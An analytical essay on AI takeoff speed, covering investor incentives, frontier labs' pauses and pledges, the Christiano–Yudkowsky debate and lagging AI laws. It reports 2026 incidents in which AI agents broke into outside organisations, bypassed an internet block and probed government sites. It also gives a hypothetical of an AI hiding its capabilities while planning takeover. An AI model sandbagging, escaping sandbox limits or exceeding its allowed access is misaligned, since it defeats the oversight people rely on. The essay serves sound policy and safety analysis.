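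Investing is then the better choice no matter how likely a hard takeoff is. At a 90% chance of one, the expected value is 15 for the investment and 10 for cash. The risk of a hard takeoff greatly lowers both values, but by the same proportion.

The result changes if cash keeps some of its value. Suppose 100 in cash would still be worth 40 after a hard takeoff, while the shares would be worth nothing.

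| Chance of a hard takeoff | Expected value of investing | Cash, if worthless in a hard takeoff | Cash, if it keeps 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 112.5 | 75 | 85 |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 25 | 55 |
| 90% | 15 | 10 | 46 |

Investing now is the better choice only if the chance of a hard takeoff is below about 56%. But if people still respected property after a hard takeoff, shares in the company that caused it might be worth a fortune and cash very little, which would give the investor more reason to buy shares.

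He could also spend the money now. If spending it today would give him 100 worth of enjoyment, he would have had that even if a takeoff came later, so investing is better only if the chance of a hard takeoff is below one in three. The possibility of a hard takeoff can therefore be a reason to save less, even when it gives no reason to prefer cash to shares. Corwin imagined an extreme case in which inflation soars in the last week before the change, as everyone with money spends it trying to avert the apocalypse.

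The economist James Miller had published a similar argument. In Muehlhauser (2013), in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he compared it to betting that an asteroid will miss the Earth. You should be willing to bet everything you have, because either you win or there is nobody left to collect. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

Miller reached the disturbing conclusion that a company could attract investors by choosing a plan that would destroy humanity if it failed. Suppose 100 invested in an AI project has a 10% chance of becoming worth 500, and otherwise becomes worthless. The expected value is 50, so investors would rather keep the 100 in cash. Now suppose the founder switches to a plan that has the same chance of success but would destroy humanity if it failed. The investment still has an expected value of 50, but the expected value of cash falls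 to 10, because cash is also worthless if the project fails. Investors would now prefer the shares, even though the project is no more likely to succeed.

Miller argued in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity* (2012) that these incentives could lead a company to harm society, for example by deliberately making its software incompatible with a design meant to keep AI friendly. Hanson summarised the mechanism in a comment published with the chapter. A share price estimates a company's returns only in the cases where money still has value, while people care about all the cases. If a takeoff would make money worthless, it has the same effect on the share price whether it makes everyone happy or kills everyone, so the company has no financial reason to pay for the better outcome.

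### When the company could cause the takeoff

Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Miller, objected that nobody can affect an asteroid by betting on it, but investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project and encourage others to refuse. Miller answered with a story about a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation. The mine's owner tells each investor that others will provide the money if he doesn't, that the project can probably go ahead without his share, and that someone else will eventually dig there. If the monster wakes, the investor will suffer whether or not he invested, so he may as well have a share of the metal.

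Miller argues that a self-interested investor considers how much his own money changes the chance that the company will destroy humanity, not how high that chance is overall. For most investors, the change is close to zero. In another invented example, a thousand people each have 100 in cash and value everything else in their lives at 10,000. There is already a 20% chance of a hard takeoff that would destroy all of it. Each person who invests in a new project turns the 100 into 150 if things go well, but raises the chance of that takeoff by 0.01 percentage points.

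Investing raises each person's expected total by 34 to 39, whatever the others do. But if they all invest, the chance of a hard takeoff rises to 30%, and each person's expected total is 7,105, compared with 8,080 if nobody invests. So the argument for investing works for one person but not for the group, or for anyone whose decision has as much effect as the group's, such as the head of the company.

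A company's excuse that rivals would take its place if it stopped depends on whether they really would. Stopping achieves little if rivals would reach the same point a week later, but it may delay everyone if they are a year behind or make progress mainly by copying the leader. Outsiders have good reason to check the companies' reasoning, because the companies best able to judge this also benefit from concluding that they are easy to replace.

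Hanson accepted Miller's logic but thought his assumptions extreme and unlikely. Miller imagined one public company building a whole system so quickly that nobody could react, whereas Hanson still expected many firms to make small advances. If Hanson is right, no company can cause a takeoff by itself, and share prices mostly reflect outcomes in which money keeps its value. Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless if the chance of an intelligence explosion is low enough, and that past technologies support Hanson. But the danger Miller described remains even with many firms, because the harm in the example above comes from a thousand small contributions.

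Hanson also thought that a private company would be more likely than a public one to attempt such a project, and might weigh the worst outcome better. According to the figures he cited, 83% of private firms are run by a controlling shareholder. Such an owner makes the whole decision, so he can't dismiss his share of the danger as close to zero. But he also receives much more of the profit, and may still go ahead if he values it enough or thinks a rival will get there first.

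In their 2008 exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky suggested two ways for competitors to protect themselves from losing everything. Hanson noted that firms mind a rival's success less if they own large shares in each other. Yudkowsky added that the outcome would be less unequal if competitors could make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects. Either arrangement would help if one company wins a soft takeoff, but not if the takeoff makes shares and contracts worthless, unless the firms also use the agreement to slow down.

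### Ordinary businesses in 2026

Most businesses are customers of AI companies, and they were adopting AI fairly steadily. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The US Census Bureau asks a much broader range of firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026).

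If AI adoption keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will take more than four and a half years to reach half of US firms. If it instead keeps growing by the same proportion every eight months, it will take a little under three. At either rate, many businesses would have time to adapt during a ten-year soft takeoff. At the recent pace, about one more firm in a hundred would start using AI during a two-month takeoff.

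These figures don't show what the businesses expect. A firm that had never heard of a takeoff might buy AI tools to save money. So might a firm that thought a hard takeoff likely, for the reason given in the first investment example. Subscriptions are also cheap and easy to cancel, so a business can try one without a settled view of the future. The flat figure for earnings suggests that many firms were still finding out whether AI was useful to them.

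An ordinary business can prepare for a soft takeoff by retraining staff, avoiding long commitments to equipment that AI might make obsolete, and buying shares in the companies most likely to gain. These steps wouldn't help with a hard takeoff. Businesses that pay for AI services also contribute to the outcome, because their payments help developers buy the computers for the next model. Each business's contribution is tiny, like those of the investors in Miller's mine, so very few would cancel a useful service to avoid making it.

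### Pledges and pauses at the frontier

A frontier developer can't plausibly say that its choices make no difference. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (both February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

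A company may keep developing AI it considers dangerous if it thinks that stopping alone would do little to reduce the danger. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 10% if every company races, 9% if it alone stops, and 2% if they all stop. If it stops alone, it loses most of its business and lowers the risk by one percentage point, while an agreement to stop together would lower the risk by eight. A company that reasons this way will keep going while calling for an agreement. The company may be sincere, and its estimates may even be right, but every other company can make the same argument. The danger may be greatest in a close race, when no company is far enough ahead to pause.

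Developers paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) describe a two-week pause in the training that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

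In September OpenAI went further, saying it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involved tools. An agent had got past a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

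The lead among AI models changed hands so often that a developer could lose it by pausing for even two weeks. These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which we would not expect from a simple reading of Miller. But they followed incidents that could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulations. Those hurt a company while money still has value, so its share price can reflect the danger. A long pause that no incident had prompted, while rivals carried on, would be much better evidence that a company was giving weight to a hard takeoff.

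A company can usually replace one investor's money with another's, but it can't quickly replace a large part of its research staff. Yudkowsky had wanted engineers to be able to walk out if a board tried to stop them. They could use the same power against a board that refused to stop development. In July 2026, staff wrote a public letter about the speed of development, *Pacing the Frontier*.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment and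 agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Musk, who owns a rival developer, posted "Dario is right".

Evaluators are the easiest of the three for a company to accept on its own, because it can let them in without slowing its training. Coordination is harder, since each company gains if the others slow down and it doesn't. Evaluators might help with coordination too, by letting rivals check whether a company is keeping its word.

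Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join the call. Three days after the essay appeared, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). His position is consistent if the main dangers are faults that each company can find and fix before a release. It is weaker if the danger comes from the speed of the whole race, because each company could test every model carefully and still help bring on a takeoff. Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, the kind of power that Hanson hoped would make an owner consider the worst outcome, though he may have considered it and thought it unlikely.

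## How speed limits what governments and the public can do

OpenAI was able to pause its own training in 2026 just by deciding to. A government that wants to stop dangerous training usually has to draft and pass a law, then wait for it to take effect, which can take years. Slower AI progress should therefore help governments, but some people who expected a hard takeoff doubted that it would.

### Social shear and the resistive term

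Finney (1998) thought "social shear", the strain between those who push ahead and those who hang back, might come from people's natural conservatism and from the older technology already in use. He suggested that economic growth might then be a poor measure of progress. Hanson replied that the rate at which people absorb change has always limited growth. That is a good answer for products sold to the public, but an AI project that uses a discovery to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for the public. Slow public adoption could therefore limit how fast ordinary life changes without limiting the takeoff.

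The subject came up again in May 2001, in an Extropians thread called *making microsingularities*. Finney imagined a discipline of "Singularity Engineering" for altering a society's path towards a singularity and so affecting the outcome. Anne Marie Tobias (2001) expected technology to pull humanity apart, much as a black hole stretches whatever falls into it. She thought scientists would augment themselves first, followed by business people, American farmers, people in the slums of Nairobi, and finally Tibetan goat herders.

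Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the world's last hunter-gatherers to join "the transhuman club" on the same day he did, since a friendly superintelligence wouldn't favor people with money. If he was right, a hard takeoff would be over before much of a gap could open between rich and poor. But this depends on the AI being friendly to everyone. If it served only the company or government that built it, a hard takeoff would leave the widest gap between its builder and everyone else.

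One commenter in Hanson's 1998 discussion thought most of humanity would not take part in a singularity, and that those who did would still need protection from everyone else's outrage. Power failures and other faults would interrupt them too. The commenter argued that such obstacles act as a "resistive term" that can keep any singularity from running to infinity.

Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, suggested that the equation for growth might contain such a term, unnoticed because it had been zero at every speed people had experienced. He gave the example of a misguided AI trying to halt or reverse the progress of other AIs, as some people would, and asked whether the result would be a soft takeoff or a series of failed ones. Molloy (2001), in *Who Owns The Singularity?*, answered that it would be "hard takeoff or no takeoff", though he also wondered whether lawsuits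 in the United States might multiply fast enough to stifle innovation.

Neither man wrote down an equation, but a simple one shows what they disagreed about. Suppose that an AI's ability, y, starts at 1 and would reach infinity after one year if nothing resisted it. Resistance of strength r then holds it back in proportion to its ability:

growth of y per year = y² − r × y

If r is more than 1, resistance is stronger from the start and ability falls. If r is less than 1, ability still goes to infinity, but later, after 1.4 years if r is 0.5 and 2.6 years if r is 0.9. This is Molloy's "hard takeoff or no takeoff". But if resistance grows with the cube of ability, so that the last term is r × y³, growth slows and ability levels off at 1/r, which is closer to what Jones had in mind.

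Resistance can delay runaway AI self-improvement, but it can't stop it unless the resistance grows faster than the feedback. Public alarm might grow that fast, but courts and legislatures don't work a hundred times faster when AI does.

### Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant deliberately giving up the most dangerous lines of research before the technology existed.

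Most people on the Extropians list disliked the idea, and some didn't share Joy's aim. An early reply distinguished the end of people as they have always been from the end of all minds like ours, and many Extropians hoped to leave ordinary humanity behind. More (2000), in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, complained that Joy had ignored earlier thinking about these technologies and that relinquishment was unrealistic. In *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), Finney passed on an article by a critic who pointed to the failure to control nuclear research in Iraq and North Korea, and who thought bans on research would need a global police state "even to fail plausibly".

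Readers of *Wired*, which had published the essay, were more sympathetic. The magazine printed responses from 85 of them that summer. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), written by a list member who had expected them to attack Joy, reports with disappointment that most were favourable. A government that wanted to restrict the research might therefore have had more support than the list's members assumed, although people who write to a magazine aren't a fair sample of the public.

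Finney's more useful criticism was that Joy should not have treated biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together, because they pose very different threats. The three also differ in how easily a government could enforce a ban. A dangerous germ might come from a small laboratory, but in 2026 the most capable AI systems came from a few companies with enormous data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), the biggest could draw about 946 megawatts. Inspectors could find a building like that without a police state, but they would have much more trouble finding a software improvement that let an AI advance on computers its owner already had. A hard takeoff might start with such an improvement.

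Relinquishment also has a timing problem. People could wait for clear signs of danger before giving up the research if the takeoff will be soft, but if it will be hard, they have to give it up before the danger is obvious, when it is most difficult to persuade anyone. In the same exchange, Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, raised making the singularity come sooner as a third option besides relinquishment and "wait and see".

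### Would a slow singularity be safer?

In May 2001, Yudkowsky called the slow scenario "silly". Samantha Atkins (2001), another member of the list, objected that the fast path assumed "friggin magic", because someone would have to build a superintelligence and also make it wise and friendly. She said a mistake would be catastrophic. She thought gradual augmentation might be the only way for people to become more than human without terror and destruction, and the best way to keep good traits such as compassion. It also would not be imposed on everyone else by a few people or one AI.

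Yudkowsky replied that the fast path meant only that an AI would go from a certain threshold to superintelligence in a fairly short time, whether or not the AI was friendly. He described the slow path as one where AI would reach human level and then stay there for fifty years. He thought people found this natural only because they imagined the AI as a person.

Samantha Atkins answered that this missed her point. She thought it would probably be much better for people, or at least less cataclysmic, if the full singularity didn't come within a decade or two. Even if Yudkowsky could build what he described, she doubted that most of humanity would be happy with it.

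The next day, Yudkowsky separated the question of whether a slow singularity was desirable from the question of whether a hard takeoff was possible. If it was possible, he asked, would slowing down on purpose really help? He gave four reasons to doubt it:

1. The programmers would get longer to study a nearly human AI, but if they had designed it well to be friendly, they shouldn't need the time.
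2. They would be keeping an AI that could become superintelligent in their basement. The news would get out and people would panic.
3. An unfriendly AI might refuse to slow down. If all the friendly ones agreed to wait, someone would sooner or later build one that didn't.
4. Once the news was public, policy would partly determine what happened next, and policymakers would put off the decision for ever.

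The third reason is a strong argument against one project slowing down alone, but not against slowing every project, as a law or treaty would try to do, or against slowing down earlier, before any AI can refuse. The first reason depends on the programmers knowing their design is safe before they test it. Within three years Yudkowsky himself had stopped taking friendliness for granted. If programmers can learn how to make an AI safe only by working with one that is nearly human, the extra time might be what they need most.

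The fourth reason is a prediction about politics. If policymakers never decide, the extra time in a longer takeoff would be wasted, but a hard takeoff wouldn't make them decide either. It would leave the decision to whoever was running the AI, which was part of Samantha Atkins's objection.

Brian Atkins wrote that about 150,000 people died every day, so waiting ten years would mean a great many deaths just to spare the survivors a fright. He assumed that a quick singularity would save those people. His figure comes to about 550 million deaths in ten years, or roughly 9% of the world's population in 2001. Samantha Atkins was worried about a disaster that would kill everyone. Even if we accept Brian Atkins's assumption and count only people alive at the time, a ten-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than about nine percentage points.

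### Christiano's test

Twenty years later, Yudkowsky argued about warning signs with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* had defended gradual progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, it would become obvious that something enormous was happening before the situation got desperate, so people could test weaker systems and bring governments in. In a fast one, conventional opinion might still be that such AI was thirty years away. But so many governments and companies would take part in a slow takeoff that nobody would control the outcome, while in a fast one a single careful project might at least do everything right.

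Christiano proposed testing takeoff speed by whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expected that it would. World output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Nobody could miss growth of 19%, so governments would know that something had changed while AI was still much weaker than it was going to be.

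People might get less than four years of warning even if the test is met. For example, output could grow by 3% a year for three years, grow by 84% in the fourth, and double in the fifth. This would meet the test because output would have doubled over four years before it doubled in one, but people would have seen only about a year of unusual growth before the one-year doubling. Christiano expected acceleration to be smoother than that, and also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one.

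Christiano's main argument was about incentives. If a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, Yudkowsky answered that investors don't search for opportunities that thoroughly. Plenty of people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but hardly any of it went to work like theirs. He also thought the weaker AI might exist for only a month, or even an hour, before the stronger one, just as an almost critical atomic pile preceded the first critical one by about an hour.

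The case for expecting weaker systems first is convincing, and Yudkowsky mostly accepted it. Governments need to know how much earlier those systems would come and whether anyone would recognise their significance. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Someone publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The AI improves at a steady rate, but a government that watched only for effects on society would get almost no warning.

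### Warnings that nobody acts on

Yudkowsky also doubted that institutions would act on a clear warning. Christiano had written that everyone would probably already be "freaking out" by the time very powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which alarmed everyone, but regulators still kept to their leisurely pace, and rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He thought people who worry about AI imagine a frightened public doing what they themselves would do.

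Covid seems a fair example of institutions reacting in their own way, but they did act. Governments closed schools and borders within weeks, and companies developed and sold vaccines in about a year, far faster than usual. That would be quick enough to matter in a soft takeoff that lasted ten years, but much too slow in a takeoff that lasted two months.

Yudkowsky also argued that regulation might hide the economic signs of AI progress. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and then had to wait for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. An AI company might also solve self-driving cars and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules, so his scenario never includes a four-year doubling of output.

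Christiano agreed that some places would refuse to build things but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He argued that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and much else, and that a country that allowed this would grow quickly. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries make the same mistakes with remarkable consistency, and gave closed borders as an example.

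An AI might hide how capable it is. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that wants to destroy humanity, needs an IQ of 800 to do it, and doubles its IQ every six months. Its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year, which would look like a year of disappointing progress to everyone else. Governments that relied on testing models would be reassured while the danger was growing. This is a reason to look at how an AI behaves when it doesn't know anyone is testing it.

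Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because a forecast of sudden disaster can't be confirmed until the disaster happens. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any such disaster, but admitted that this might come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

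### How the two forecasts looked in 2026

World output was growing at far below 10% a year in 2026, and so even further below 19%. This doesn't refute Christiano, because his test concerns the order of events, and output hadn't doubled in a single year either. But his signal had not yet appeared, so a government that had decided to wait for it would not have acted.

Other signs Christiano expected had partly arrived. He thought that annual spending on AI research, then perhaps $10 billion, would eventually reach trillions, while Yudkowsky said his own model all but ruled this out. In 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This is a large public signal of the kind Christiano described, though it isn't the same measure, because the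 money pays for data centres that serve ordinary customers as well as research.

Christiano also expected AI to make the whole field of AI research twice as fast at some point before a runaway. By October 2026, METR thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, partly because of AI. His condition wasn't yet met, because Anthropic is only one company. Still, this speedup is much closer to his picture than to Yudkowsky's, in which the decisive system might have no predecessor that did much AI research.

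However, Christiano's own illustration was that after the first doubling of research speed, the next might take six months, the one after it three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to a year, so someone who accepts his view of gradual progress could still expect only about that long between an unmistakable sign in AI research and a runaway.

Regulation explains only part of why the economy had changed so little. AI companies sold heavily to programmers, who don't need a regulator's permission to use a coding assistant, and Yudkowsky had named coding as a business where income might jump. Most firms had not adopted AI yet. Slow adoption, like the regulation he blamed, can keep AI from affecting the growth figures even while it improves quickly in the laboratory.

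### Laws that start in 2027 and 2028

Governments have passed AI laws without waiting for economic growth to double. Illinois enacted an AI audit law in July 2026, with audits to begin in 2028. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI models, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The European Union, by contrast, postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

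The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can do would grow during each wait if it kept doubling every four months.

| Measure | Settled | Duties begin | Wait | Task length grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | By April 2026 | January 2027 | At least 8 months | At least 4 times |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | July 2026 | December 2027 | About 16 months | About 16 times |
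| Illinois audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 18 months | At least 23 times |
| EU high-risk duties, second group | July 2026 | August 2028 | About 24 months | About 64 times |

In the 18 months between the Illinois law's enactment and the first audits, the length of tasks AI can do would double four and a half times. If AI could do a 16-hour task when the state enacted the law, it could do tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, when the audits began. Auditors who trained on the systems of 2026 would be examining something quite different, though not necessarily 23 times as intelligent or as dangerous, because task length doesn't measure intelligence.

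A delay matters less if the law uses general terms. A duty to test a company's most capable model applies to whatever that model is in 2028, while a list of particular tests may be useless by then. The EU's postponed duties are also a weaker example than the others, because they mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions, not the training of frontier models.

At the start of December 2026, New York's law was a month from taking effect and the others were a year or more away. In May, Clark (2026) had written in *Import AI 458* that an AI able to develop its own successor might arrive within two years. That period ends in May 2028, a few months after the Illinois audits start and before the second group of EU duties begins. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, could easily be wrong, and even if he is right, such an AI might not improve quickly.

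Agreements without legal force came much faster. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). If the companies keep their word, outside auditors could start work well before Illinois requires them. But a company that found its promise too burdensome could drop it, as Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

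Four days before the accord, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Talks alone can't slow a takeoff, but a working channel might be the most useful of these measures in a hard takeoff because officials could use it the same day. Each government could at least ask whether the other was seeing the same thing before assuming the worst.

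New laws are useful only if the takeoff lasts long enough for them to take effect. Suppose a government needs six months to accept that a takeoff has begun and a year to pass a law, which then takes 18 months to come into force, as in Illinois. The law would apply after three years, in time for most of a ten-year takeoff but too late for a two-month one. In a hard takeoff, a government could use only the powers it already had, so it would need to have decided beforehand who could order a halt and what evidence would justify one.

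Voters would have even less influence. The United States holds national elections every two years, so a two-month takeoff that began at a random time would have about a one-in-twelve chance of including an election. The public could protest or go to court, but it could hardly replace the people in charge. Samantha Atkins thinks people should have a say, which would require asking them before a hard takeoff began.

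### Whether the incidents worked as warnings

The incidents of 2026 gave governments more concrete evidence than a forecast could. AI agents from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and some of OpenAI's agents probed US government sites. People found out about these events within weeks or months, long before any takeoff. Christiano expected early signs of this kind.

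The companies paused some of their work, but politicians responded less consistently. US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026). OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, September 2026), then presided over the accord two weeks later.

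The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer and competition law, was also investigating several AI companies. That inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), so the disclosure did not prompt it. In Britain, a government update on 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026).

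The White House accord came about eleven weeks after the first public report of the break-in. That is quick for politics and doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that policymakers put things off for ever. But by early October the incidents had led to investigations and promises, and no binding national law in the United States. This fits his milder prediction that frightened institutions would react in their own ways and leave out most of what the worried experts wanted.

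A modest reaction may have been reasonable, because the incidents were break-ins and did not show an AI improving itself out of control. They were good warnings about whether companies could contain their agents, but they showed much less about how fast AI might advance. A government could tighten computer security in response and still be unprepared for a takeoff. METR's November assessment was a warning about speed, but Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from the public version, so legislators and voters could not judge the warning for themselves.

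If a warning does persuade governments to act, they will also need to plan how to lift the restrictions. Christiano said a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. Suppose a law bans such use for two years while AI keeps getting better at other work. When the ban ends, research might become several times faster within weeks instead of gradually over the two years. A government could reduce this danger by also limiting the training of more capable systems and by lifting the limits in stages.
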